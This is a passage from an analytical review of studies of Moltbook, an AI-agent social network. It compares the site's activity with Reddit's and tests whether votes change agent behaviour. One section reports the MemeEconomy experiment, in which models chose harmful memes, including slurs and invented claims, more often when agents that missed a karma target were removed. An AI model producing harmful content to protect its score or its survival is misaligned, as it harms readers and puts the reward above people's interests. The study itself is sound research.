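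The earliest post that Li links to consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers this too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but the agents ran on trained models that can easily write about such subjects. Li's description matches a post by an agent called Dominus. Lewis reports that on the night of that post, Dominus submitted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Software was evidently submitting the comments, but that doesn't show who chose the subjects.

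### Influence without typing

An owner can shape a post without writing any of it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares a Moltbook agent to a programmable persona, because its owner's files can set its beliefs, manner and subjects. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that those files stay on the owner's machine. Researchers therefore usually can't tell whether an agent that preaches was instructed to.

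Luo and colleagues looked for the owners' influence by comparing posts from 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features such as topics, moral language and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, and this held even for agents with no public biography. The researchers think agents absorb these traits from the conversations and documents they handle in everyday work. But an agent without a public biography may still have private instructions, and owners who typed the posts themselves would produce the same resemblance.

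People also trigger agents by hand. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a separate study of OpenClaw agents, found that the agents rarely scheduled tasks for themselves and that users often had to trigger them. An owner who tells an agent to check Moltbook makes the timing of its posts less regular, but the model may still choose the subject and write every word. Li's human-influenced group could therefore include many posts that agents wrote on their own.

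### Meta's purchase and the months after

Moltbook kept growing after 6 February, although Li wrote that month that it had largely wound down by then. On 3 March the site listed 2.85 million agents and 1.77 million posts, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved the Moltbook team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Registrations then slowed. On 6 June the site listed 2.90 million agents, of which 206,839 had a verified human owner. It was still running late in the year.

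In February the site began asking accounts to solve a lobster-themed arithmetic puzzle, written in garbled text, before their posts appeared. Models can read the text much faster than people, so the puzzle hinders someone typing by hand. But a person can still have a model solve it and then post whatever they like.

### What posts by unknown authors can show

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a later study of Moltbook, limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like, because it had not confirmed that the accounts were non-human. Researchers can still study how a newly arrived agent responds to the feed, since the agent reads the same text whoever wrote it. But to claim that agents invented a religion, they need to know who wrote the posts.

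One solution is to study only accounts that post faster than a person could. Lewis examined an agent called eudaemon_0, which wrote 6,224 comments in 11 days, 19 percent of them within a second of the previous one. Such speed makes automation very likely, but selecting accounts this way favours unusually busy ones and doesn't reveal what instructions their owners gave them.

Even though people wrote some of the posts, we can calculate an upper limit on how often agents did something. If agents acting alone wrote a share w of all posts, and a behaviour appears in a share r of all posts, it appears in at most r / w of the agents' own posts. Before the outage, Li's keywords for hostility to humans matched 0.43 percent of posts. If agents acting alone wrote half the posts, at most 0.86 percent of theirs matched, and if they wrote 15 percent, at most 2.9 percent did. The share could also be zero,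 because people could have written all the matching posts.

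## February to October 2026: how Moltbook's activity compares with Reddit's

Researchers can't establish who wrote each Moltbook post, but they can count posts, comments and replies and compare the totals with Reddit's. The longest record is in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, which De Marzo, Marin and Garcia revised in October 2026. Between 27 January and 6 October, their crawler gathered about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from some 185,000 agents.

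Most of those agents joined early and then became inactive. About 124,000 were active in the busiest week, soon after launch, and the weekly number later fell to less than a tenth of that. In October the site still received roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen agents a day posted or commented for the first time.

### Spam and missing comments

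Bots flooded some threads with repetitive comments. To find these threads, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia applied two tests to every post with at least five stored comments. One caught posts where fewer than half the comments had unique text. The other caught posts where the number of different commenters was less than a fifth of the number of comments. They removed 33,578 posts this way, only 0.8 percent of the total, but those posts held about 10 million comments, half of all those stored.

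The second test could also remove real conversations. If two agents exchange eleven comments under a post and nobody else comments, the number of commenters is 18 percent of the number of comments, which is below the limit. It is unclear whether failing one test was enough to exclude a post.

The crawler also missed some material. Moltbook's servers return at most 100 comments per request, so the crawler had to assemble larger threads from several requests and may have lost parts of them. The researchers therefore left threads of 100 or more comments out of their analysis of thread shape and timing. Only 0.49 percent of posts reached that size, but they received about 62 percent of all comments, so the results on thread shape may not hold for viral threads. From June onwards, the crawler caught only about 85 percent of new posts as they appeared.

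### Viral posts and fading attention

On both sites, a few posts get far more comments than the rest. This heavy tail can be described by a power law, in which the number of posts with x comments falls as x^−α, so a larger α means fewer giant threads. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia estimated α at 2.22 for Moltbook posts with at least 100 comments, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for Reddit in *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018). They concluded that giant threads are somewhat rarer on Moltbook.

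The two exponents may not be comparable. An exponent can describe how many posts have exactly x comments or how many have more than x, and for the same data the first exponent is larger by one. The Moltbook exponent describes posts with exactly x comments. *Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards* (Medvedev, Delvenne and Lambiotte, 2018) gives Reddit's 1.7 as the exponent for posts with more than x comments. It also calls the line on its graph "a guide for an eye", so 1.7 may not be a fitted value.

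| Exponent | How much rarer posts become with each tenfold rise in comments |
|---|---|
| Moltbook, 2.22 | About 17 times |
| Reddit, if 1.7 describes posts with exactly x comments | About 5 times |
| Reddit, if 1.7 describes posts with more than x comments | About 50 times |

Giant threads are either rarer or more common on Moltbook than on Reddit, depending on the reading. *Deconstructing the structure of online conversations on Reddit* (Yu and Dhillon, 2022) sampled 250,000 Reddit posts from 2018, all with comments, and the largest thread had 14,001 comments. If the pattern in the middle row also held for the largest threads, the largest in a sample of that size would probably have had millions of comments, so this sample favours the last row.

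The power law, with an exponent of about 2.0, fits Moltbook's launch period well. Over the full eight months, the tail fits a lognormal distribution better, meaning that the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve.

Attention also seems to fade in a familiar way. For each half hour of a post's life, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia calculated how much its comments had grown:

γ(t) = average of N(t) / N(t − 30 minutes) − 1

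The growth rate of a post's comment count fell with the post's age t as t^−1.23. The researchers consider this close to the 1/t pattern that *Trends in Social Media* (Asur, Huberman and colleagues, 2011) described for trending topics on Twitter, and conclude that a post ten hours old receives comments at about a tenth of the rate of a post one hour old.

A slope near −1 is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose a post receives two comments every half hour. Its total rises from 18 to 20 in the last half hour of its fifth hour, an increase of 11 percent, and from 198 to 200 in the last half hour of its fiftieth hour, an increase of 1 percent. The measure falls roughly as 1/t even though comments arrive at a constant rate, because each new comment is a smaller share of a growing total.

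Other figures do show attention fading, and they closely match Reddit's. After one day, the average Moltbook post had 98.3 percent of the comments it would have after three days. If comments had arrived at a steady rate, it would have had a third. On Reddit, Medvedev and colleagues found that only about 1.5 percent of comments arrived more than a day after the post. Platform design could explain much of this similarity. Reddit's hot score moves old posts down the feed, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook also stores a hot score for its posts. Agents that mostly see new posts will mostly comment on new posts, regardless of what they have learned about human attention.

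### Many processes make heavy tails

Heavy tails are weak evidence of inherited norms because many processes produce them, as Holtz (2026) pointed out in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, a study of the site's first three and a half days. Activity was heavy-tailed, and any two agents were on average about three steps apart in the network of replies, but non-social systems can also have both properties.

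Repeated multiplication is one such process. Suppose every post starts with one comment, and in each of ten rounds a coin toss decides whether its comment count doubles or stays the same. The most common result is 32 comments, but about one post in a thousand ends up with 1,024. Each doubling adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of a post's count, and the sum of many random steps tends towards a bell curve. The counts therefore roughly follow a lognormal distribution, the shape that fits Moltbook's tail.

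On a real forum, the ranking program can amplify a post's popularity, because comments and votes make the post more visible, which brings more comments and votes. Medvedev and colleagues describe this process on Reddit and cite Gilbert's finding that the site overlooked 52 percent of its most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Since the same link could fail at first and succeed later, its content can't fully explain its success.

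Threads can also grow by branching, in which each comment attracts a random number of replies after a random delay. Medvedev and colleagues built a model of this kind that ignores the comments' content. It reproduced the shapes of Reddit threads better than a model in which popular comments attract more replies. Since a model without language can reproduce the shape of human threads, finding the same shape in agents' threads can't show that agents learned their behaviour from people.

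A heavy tail doesn't rule out learned norms either, since agents that had learned from Reddit to join busy threads would also produce one. Moltbook's totals can't separate the explanations because they were collected without an intervention like the one in the 2023 network experiment, where hiding friend counts removed the hubs.

### Threads that grow wider but hardly deeper

A thread's depth is its longest chain of replies, and its width is the largest number of comments at any one level. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia divided both by √n, where n is the thread's total number of comments, and plotted one against the other on logarithmic scales. The points fell along a line with a slope of −0.97, the same inverse relationship that earlier studies reported for people.

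The match hides a large difference. Threads fall along such a line whenever depth multiplied by width is roughly proportional to n. That happens if depth and width grow together, and it also happens if only the width grows. In Reddit data from 2008, both grew roughly as √n. On Moltbook, depth grows as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1. For a thread that grows from 25 comments to 100, a fourfold increase, this gives:

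| | Moltbook | Growth as √n, as on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4^0.1 = 1.15, a rise of about 15% | 4^0.5 = 2, a doubling |
| Width | 4^1.1 = 4.6 times as wide | 4^0.5 = 2, a doubling |

If the thread's longest chain started at three comments, it would reach six on the Reddit pattern but usually stay at three on Moltbook.

Moltbook threads with at least 25 comments have a median depth of three. Yu and Dhillon found the same median depth on Reddit, but the median thread in their sample had only six comments. *Characterizing behavioral trends in a community driven discussion platform* (2019) reports that people also find it easier to widen a discussion than to deepen it, because continuing a nested exchange takes more effort than starting a new one. Agents show the same tendency much more strongly.

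The threads are flat because comments attract few replies, an average of 0.07 each in Holtz's data. At that rate, 100 comments directly on a post would attract seven replies, and those seven would attract about half a reply between them. In branching models, depth grows with the square root of the number of comments only when each comment attracts about one reply on average.

Estimates of the share of flat threads, in which nobody replied to a comment, vary widely. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6 percent of threads with comments were flat, while De Marzo, Marin and Garcia put the share at 13.2 percent. The lower figure covers only threads with 25 or more comments, where at least one reply is likely. The median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' dataset had two commenters. Their crawler also missed some nested replies, which would make threads look flatter than they were.

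Thread shape may also have changed over time, just as the early power law in comments per post didn't last. The distribution of thread depths had one peak at launch but two over eight months.

### Whether anyone replies

In the first three and a half days, 94.6 percent of posts received a comment. In the eight-month data, after the spam filter, about 44 percent did. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share fell quickly, from 90.1 percent in the weeks before 5 February, when the site shortened the wait between visits to 30 minutes, to 32.0 percent in the weeks after. Agents produced new posts faster than other agents commented on them.

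Automated posts also lower the figure. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines ten public datasets and covers 27 January to 28 February. It contains 148,335 agents, 1,044,201 posts, 3,156,286 comments and 5,154 submolts. Of the posts, 65.6 percent had no comments. But 57.2 percent of all posts contained only a short piece of code for trading or creating tokens in a scheme called mbc-20, which gave other agents little to discuss. The paper also reports an average of 137.8 comments per agent, but its totals give about 21. The higher figure may cover only the agents that commented.

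Reciprocity is the share of links between agents that run both ways, where a link from agent A to agent B means that A commented on something B wrote. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) also measured it, for Moltbook's first twelve days.

| Study | Period | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | About 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | To 28 February | 2.9% |
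| Zerhoudi and colleagues | To 9 March | 3.3% |

Price and colleagues counted only comments made directly on posts, so they missed the most natural way of replying, which is for an agent to answer a commenter under its own post. Holtz counted these replies. His figure may also be high because a few very busy agents commented on much of a small population, so anyone who commented on one of them was likely to complete a two-way link. Such links would have become a smaller share of the total as thousands of less active agents arrived.

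Zerhoudi and colleagues report a reciprocity rate of 3.3 percent, with 18,855 reciprocal pairs among 1,151,825 links. Dividing pairs by links gives only 1.6 percent, but the 3.3 percent figure makes sense if each pair counts as two links.

They compare it with 30 to 60 percent for human online communities and 22 percent for Twitter, though the Twitter figure is about who follows whom, not who answers whom. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by applying one method to both sites. It covers Moltbook up to 31 July and Reddit from January to July 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own communities, and records who commented on whom in every connected group of three users. Groups in which one user commented on two others, who neither replied nor interacted with each other, were much more common on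 Moltbook. Two-way exchanges and chains were more common on Reddit.

Agents also seldom return to their own threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents never commented in 91.4 percent of the threads they had started. They report that Reddit users take part in 30 to 40 percent of theirs. The heartbeat routine, which had agents check the feed and move on, may be a simpler explanation than a failure to follow a basic forum norm. The researchers also found that agents tended to ignore general advice from the site until it became a step in that routine. An instruction in the routine to read and answer replies might therefore deepen the threads without any change to the models.

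### Who takes part and for how long

A larger share of agents post on Moltbook than users do on Reddit, but a smaller share comment. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that 98 percent of active Moltbook agents wrote at least one post and 25 percent wrote a comment. In the Reddit data, 78 percent posted and 41 percent commented. But Moltbook's commenters averaged 390 comments each, compared with 62 on Reddit.

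Agents also stayed for less time than Reddit users. Tens of thousands were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months or more. On Reddit, the number of users was fairly even across all lengths of stay, apart from a peak at the very shortest. The comparison favours Reddit because the site was already more than two years old when the study period began in January 2008, so many established users were there from the first day, while every Moltbook agent was new.

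Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 percent of agents with at least five actions had been silent for more than two days when the data ended on 9 March. They counted these agents as having left, but an agent that posts twice a week could be silent that long between posts. Even when an agent did leave, the reason may have had little to do with the agent itself, since it stops posting when its owner stops running it. These figures therefore partly measure how quickly people lost interest in Moltbook.

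### Five communities side by side

Site-wide comparisons combine very different topics, such as philosophy and token trading. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing five communities that exist under the same names on both sites: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, where people confess things that trouble them. The posts and comments from both sites cover the same two weeks, 27 January to 9 February 2026, so the human data are much more recent than the 2008 archives.

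| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Posts and comments | 73,899 | 189,838 |
| Most by a single author | 4,219 | 216 |
| Share written by the most active 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Gini coefficient of activity | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Authors active in two or more of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% |

Only 2.35 percent of the 5,042 most active Reddit authors in the sample took part in more than one of the five communities, so Reddit's larger population doesn't explain the difference in the last row. However, these communities made up a larger part of early Moltbook than they do of Reddit, so agents were more likely to come across several of them.

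Other studies seem to show the opposite. In MoltNet, 85.6 percent of agents were active in only one submolt, and Di Ciocco and colleagues found that agents concentrated their comments in fewer communities than Reddit users did. The results probably conflict because of the submolt "general", which received most of the site's posts. The site-wide figures count agents that never leave "general" as active in only one community. Goyal and colleagues' sample excludes those agents because it covers only agents that posted or commented in at least one of the five topic communities, and these often visited several.

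Agents that are active in several communities make those communities look more alike. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of the five communities a text came from. It was right 60.3 percent of the time on Moltbook and 74.1 percent on Reddit. When they kept only authors active in a single community, accuracy rose to 80.2 percent on Moltbook and barely changed on Reddit. So language models can keep to a community's subject, and much of the similarity comes from the third of agents that were active in more than one of the five communities and probably wrote in the same style in each.

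Agents choose their communities less by subject than people do. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped communities that shared unusually many users, then measured how similar their posts' titles were on a scale where identical subjects score 1. Reddit's groups scored 0.609, compared with 0.344 for random groupings. Moltbook's scored 0.426, compared with 0.347. Over the six months, the content of Moltbook's communities, called submolts, moved further from what their names suggested, while the content of subreddits stayed about as close to their names as before.

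Moltbook's writing differed most from Reddit's in communities where people talk about their feelings. Across the five communities, Moltbook posts had 64 percent fewer words for negative emotions than Reddit posts and used "I" 72 percent less often. Goyal and colleagues also compared the contexts in which key words appeared on the two sites, such as "grief" in offmychest or "qualia" in consciousness. The average distance between these contexts was 0.345 for offmychest and 0.077 for consciousness. They suggest that models do well on consciousness because their training data contain a lot of philosophy of mind.

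Post-training is a plausible cause of the poor match on offmychest, because it teaches models to write as assistants, a role that rarely involves personal confessions. Training data can't easily explain it, since the web is full of such confessions. Goyal and colleagues could not test the post-training explanation because they did not know which models or instructions the agents used. They did check whether AI-written posts on Reddit had distorted the human data. About 1 percent of the Reddit texts strongly resembled Moltbook's, and removing them barely changed the main differences.

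## 2026: whether votes and karma change what agents do

Moltbook's agents vote on posts and collect karma, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a karma leaderboard on the site's homepage. Approval could make an agent post more. It could also change what the agent writes, if the agent repeats whatever won votes. Or the agent could value karma as a goal and give up something else to get it.

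Votes might affect how much an agent posts, what it posts, or whether it seeks karma without being told to, and each effect needs its own evidence. An agent might post more after a popular post without changing its subject or style. An agent that chases votes because its owner told it to may stop once the instruction is removed.

People do post more after positive feedback, according to the Reddit research that Feng and colleagues use as their comparison. That research includes a 2025 quasi-experiment by Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, which tries to isolate the effect of feedback without assigning it at random. Feng and colleagues also cite the 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, which measured how readers influence each other's votes rather than how authors respond to approval. In that experiment, a randomly planted upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely.

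### Posting after a popular post

Feng and colleagues looked for the same response on Moltbook. For each of about 45,000 agents with positive karma, they found the highest-scoring post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. They treated a share above 0.5 as a sign that the agent posted more actively after that success. The average share was about 0.60 among the agents with the most karma. It fell steadily to about 0.35 for agents with a karma of 5, and at lower karma it was too erratic to interpret. The researchers concluded that approval makes agents, especially popular ones, post more.

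However, 0.5 is the wrong neutral value. Suppose votes have no effect on an agent with n posts, and its best post is equally likely to be any of them. If the best post is number k, then n − k posts follow it, so the expected share is:

(1/n) × Σ (n − k)/n = (n − 1) / 2n

| Posts by the agent | Expected share after the best post |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.495 |

This error makes the test too strict for a single agent, since an agent with ten posts and a share of 0.48 is already above its neutral value. It also distorts the comparison between agents. An agent with three posts would show a share of roughly 0.35 if it ignored votes. If agents with little karma also had few posts, much of the rise from 0.35 towards 0.5 would appear even if no agent responded to approval.

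The launch could explain a share of 0.60, which the formula can't. If early posts attracted more votes than later ones, most agents' best posts would come early. Suppose an agent posts ten times, with the first four posts during the launch surge. If its best post is equally likely to be any of those four, the expected share is 0.75, even if the agent never changes its pace. Comments became much scarcer after the first days, and votes may have too.

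Karma also accumulates, so agents that kept posting after their best post had more chances to collect it. That alone could give high-karma agents a higher share. A fairer test would match each popular post with an ignored post by a similar agent on the same day, then compare how often the two agents posted over the following days.

### Drift from the persona

Feng and colleagues also tested whether success changes what agents write about. They measured how similar each agent's posts were to its public profile, or persona, before and after its most upvoted post. To do this, they converted the texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compared the embeddings using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

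After the peak, 71 percent of the 9,214 agents with a long enough profile and at least three posts wrote posts that were less like their profile. The average similarity between posts and profile fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues suggest that rewards pull agents away from their stated identities, and that larger rewards have a stronger effect.

But similarity was falling anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average for posts and comments, calculated without reference to any peak, fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. New agents may well start by introducing themselves, which would make their first posts unusually similar to their profiles.

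The token-minting wave is another possible cause. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts of minting code, 96 percent of that day's total. Minting code has little in common with any agent's profile, so an agent that had its best post in the first week and then started minting would appear to lose its persona after being rewarded. It would also have a high share of its posts after that best one, so the minting wave could produce both of Feng and colleagues' findings.

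The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. In another test, the researchers paired profiles with posts and comments from random agents and found a median similarity of 0.49, higher than the average for agents' own posts even before the peak. It is unclear how closely agents' posts reflected their profiles in the first place. Posts could also become less like an agent's profile without becoming more like whatever won votes.

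### Whether posts move towards what won votes

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether votes change what agents post. They split each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and ranked the posts in each group by upvotes minus downvotes. They separately averaged the embeddings of the top three, the bottom three, all ten, and the next ten. If votes guide an agent, its next ten posts should be closer to the top three and further from the bottom three.

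Their measure, Net Progress, combines the two movements. Distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. In this made-up example, an agent starts equally far from its popular and unpopular posts:

| | Distance from top three | Distance from bottom three |
|---|---|---|
| Current ten posts | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Next ten posts | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Change | −0.05 | +0.07 |

Net Progress = change from bottom three − change from top three = 0.07 − (−0.05) = 0.12

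A positive result alone is weak evidence that agents learn from votes, because what an agent writes about changes for many reasons, and some changes will move towards its popular posts by chance. Li, Li and Zhou therefore repeated the calculation after shuffling the scores among the ten posts, which breaks the link between each post and its votes but leaves the texts and their order unchanged. If agents learn from votes, the real scores should produce higher Net Progress than the shuffled ones.

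They did not. Both sets of results centred on zero and overlapped almost completely. A second version, which compared short sequences of words to detect changes in style, gave the same result. The researchers also found that commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it.

This is better evidence than the persona test because it has a suitable baseline. However, an agent needs at least 20 posts for one comparison, so the result describes fairly busy agents. Many posts also had no votes. If six of the ten posts have a score of zero, the choice of the bottom three is arbitrary, and the test could miss a real response. Li, Li and Zhou compared agents with shuffled scores but not with people, so it is unknown whether Reddit users would show positive Net Progress.

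The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An agent can post more after a success and write less about its stated interests without its later posts becoming more like its popular ones. The studies also examined different agents. Feng and colleagues included agents with only three posts, while Li, Li and Zhou measured general drift in agents with at least ten and found that the busiest changed least. The studies still disagree about whether votes caused the changes, and the shuffled baseline favours Li, Li and Zhou.

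### What an agent has to remember

A vote can affect an agent's later posts only if the agent reads about it. To adjust its posts to earn more karma, the agent has to know what its earlier posts said and how they scored, and it needs a reason to prefer higher scores. It also has to check the scores after others have had time to vote, since an agent that saves a note as soon as it posts will record a score of zero.

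In *Learning to Make Friends* (2025), a simulation of a social network, the prompt includes each agent's best round, with the score and what the agent did to earn it. The prompt may also include a coaching tip, and it gives the agent a single goal, to increase the rewards it values most. An agent that repeats a successful post under these conditions may be learning from feedback, but it is also following instructions.

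Moltbook's agents had much less information to act on. Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the site's features, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no persistent memory between sessions. OpenClaw does provide a memory file, but it helps only if the agent records its scores there. Until about 1 March, the routine that agents downloaded from Moltbook had no step for checking replies to their own posts. The new version made activity on an agent's posts the top priority.

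Feng and colleagues' data end on 28 February, and Li, Li and Zhou's paper is dated 19 February. Many of the agents in both studies may therefore never have learned how their posts scored. This makes the lack of adaptation unsurprising and Feng and colleagues' explanation for the extra posts less plausible. Neither study shows what the same agents would do if they saw their scores before every post.

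Repeating the Net Progress test on posts made after the change would help, though the new routine may not have worked as intended. In its first four days, the share of threads in which the original author commented went from 13.1 to 12.7 percent.

### What agents vote for

Even an agent that checked its scores would have seen few downvotes. Up to 9 March, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on posts, which means 0.6 percent of votes were negative. They put the usual share on Reddit at 10 to 20 percent. Agents rarely voted on comments. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3 percent had no upvotes, and the full set received 1,084 downvotes.

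The agents' instructions may explain part of this. Moltbook's general guidance recommended upvoting good posts, but the routine had no explicit upvoting step until the redesign. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, voting hardly changed in the first few days after the redesign. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, and the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent.

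In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put their own agents on Moltbook and instructed them to upvote every post and comment they "genuinely find interesting". The voting step asked only for upvotes, which could skew the votes towards approval. Post-training could have the same effect if it makes models reluctant to criticise, and the vote counts can't separate the two causes.

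Upvotes alone could still teach an agent something if better posts received more of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.063) between a post's length and its upvotes. But *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) found that, across 28,683 posts, short posts averaged 3.0 upvotes, medium ones 10.6 and long ones 15.8. Length still accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in upvotes, because votes varied so much within each group. Subject may matter too. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* found that, among 357 posts about science, philosophical ones received about 1.6 times as many upvotes, after allowing for the number of comments.

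A post's position in the feed may matter more than its content. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* describes a simulation in which moving news posts up the feed produced more than four times as much engagement as either of two other interventions, because agents mostly responded to whatever came first. People also favour the top of a feed, but they do so because they scroll and may stop early. An agent receives the whole feed as one text, and language models use some parts of a long text more than others. If votes on Moltbook depend mainly on position, an agent would learn little about how to write from studying its own scores.

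Total karma is an even less reliable guide. The account with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had 235,000 karma but only four posts. No post on the site had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned at most about 31,000. The researchers conclude that the site or someone else gave such accounts karma. They found practically no correlation between karma and followers (0.001).

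Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found a correlation of 0.43 in a sample of 3,050 posts. A few accounts with very high karma and few followers might explain the difference between the studies. Ting and colleagues think agents follow accounts that have earned their trust. A simpler possible explanation is that some agents have instructions like those in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, which tell them to follow any agent whose content they have upvoted several times. This rule would link upvotes to followers without any judgement about trust.

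### Why upvotes lag behind comments

Upvotes also rise more slowly with the number of comments among agents than among people. In eight months of Moltbook data, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that average upvotes grow as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, compared with a power of about 1 on Reddit. A discussion with ten times as many comments therefore has, on average, about 6.2 times as many upvotes on Moltbook and about ten times as many on Reddit.

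The cause of this must get stronger as discussions grow. A general reluctance to vote can't explain it, because if agents gave half as many upvotes to every post, the totals would halve but the exponent would stay the same. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested four possible causes and rejected them all.

| Possible explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| Large discussions attract more downvotes, so upvotes understate the response | Only 0.31% of votes are downvotes, and their share is slightly lower in large discussions. Counting them leaves the exponent at 0.79 |
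| Agents vote for well-known authors, whatever the size of the discussion | Authors' karma and followers do predict votes, but allowing for them hardly changes the effect of size. The exponent stays below 1 among authors of low, middle and high standing |
| Votes stop early while comments continue, so the data catch posts at a misleading moment | After a day, posts have 99.4% of the upvotes and 98.3% of the comments they will have after three days. Comparing posts of the same age gives an exponent of about 0.67 |
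| Large discussions are arguments, which attract replies but not approval | Words of disagreement become more common as discussions grow, but words of agreement increase faster. The exponent is lower for friendly discussions (0.754) than for contentious ones (0.788) |

Downvotes are too rare to explain why large discussions get relatively few votes. The timing test is less conclusive, because it recorded each post only once a day and most votes and comments arrive within the first day. If votes usually stop after an hour while comments continue until evening, large discussions could still end up with relatively few votes, and the daily records would not show the difference in timing.

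The test for contentious discussions relies on word lists, so it could miss polite disagreement. The results by author are more suggestive, with an exponent of 0.906 for authors with the least karma and 0.671 for those with the most. Whatever limits votes therefore seems to affect high-karma authors most.

Repeated commenting is another possible cause. An agent can comment many times on a post but, if Moltbook follows Reddit's rules, can upvote it only once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5 percent of threads with comments, a single agent other than the post's author wrote more than half the comments. If large threads contain more repeat commenters, the number of comments will grow faster than the number of agents available to vote. Counting each commenter once, instead of counting every comment, would test this. Reddit has the same limit on votes, but a few users may write a smaller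 share of the comments there.

### Karma as a goal

None of these patterns shows that agents want karma. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, came closer to showing this by changing what agents knew about the consequences of karma. In their simulated market, an agent reads about a real event, chooses a meme about it and picks a community to post it in. The post then earns or loses karma. Some memes contain harmful content, such as slurs or invented claims presented as fact.

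The researchers varied the instructions given to three models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but used the same 33 events each time. They recorded how often the models chose harmful memes.

| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise karma, with no target or threat | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Raise the karma target from 25,000 to 50,000 | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
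| Add threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Remove agents that miss the 50,000 target | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |

Simply telling agents that karma was "the only measure of success" did not make them choose more harmful memes, but a rule that removed agents with too little karma did. It would be wrong to conclude that agents ignored the first instruction, because harmful memes were a poor way to earn karma. A post in the right community earned 6b, where b is the meme's basic score. A harmful post had a 30 percent chance of removal, which cost 4b, so its expected return was:

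0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

A harmless meme with the same basic score earned 6b. The agents' instructions did not include these figures but warned that harmful memes might be removed. When the agents had to maximise karma, GPT-5.1's harmful choices fell from 27.3 to 15.2 percent, which could mean that it pursued karma more effectively. Qwen3-32B's rose from 51.5 to 59.4 percent, perhaps because it predicted that offensive posts would be popular.

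The agents also failed to learn from the karma they received. The researchers raised the chance of removal to 50 percent and told the agents. Harmful choices then earned an average of 504 karma, compared with 3,076 for other choices, but the agents did not make harmful choices less often. Most models' choices did not change much from the first round to the last. As on Moltbook, there was little sign that past scores guided later posts, even though the goal of the game was to earn karma.

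The models may have responded to the removal rule because they inferred that the task called for greater risks, not because they value their own survival. When they advised a client under the same pressure instead of investing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes even more often, by an average of 9.1 points. In both versions the experimenters supplied the goal, so the results can't show that an agent would seek karma without being told to.

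A search found no published experiment that randomly assigns votes to agents' posts and then tracks how the agents that wrote them behave. Experiments that plant a first vote measure how later voters respond. To test the effect on the agents that post, researchers could give them neutral instructions and a memory of their posts, then show them randomly chosen scores. Readers' feeds would have to stay the same so that posts with extra votes did not also get extra replies. A control group of agents would never see their scores.

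If agents posted sooner after a high score, approval would be affecting how much they post. If their next posts resembled the high-scoring ones, it would also be affecting what they write. Testing whether agents value karma would require making them choose between posting and something else, such as a task for their owner that uses the same limited number of actions. So far, neither Moltbook nor the meme market has shown an agent neglecting such a task to collect votes without being instructed to.

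## 2025 and 2026: hostility, pile-ons and political division among agents

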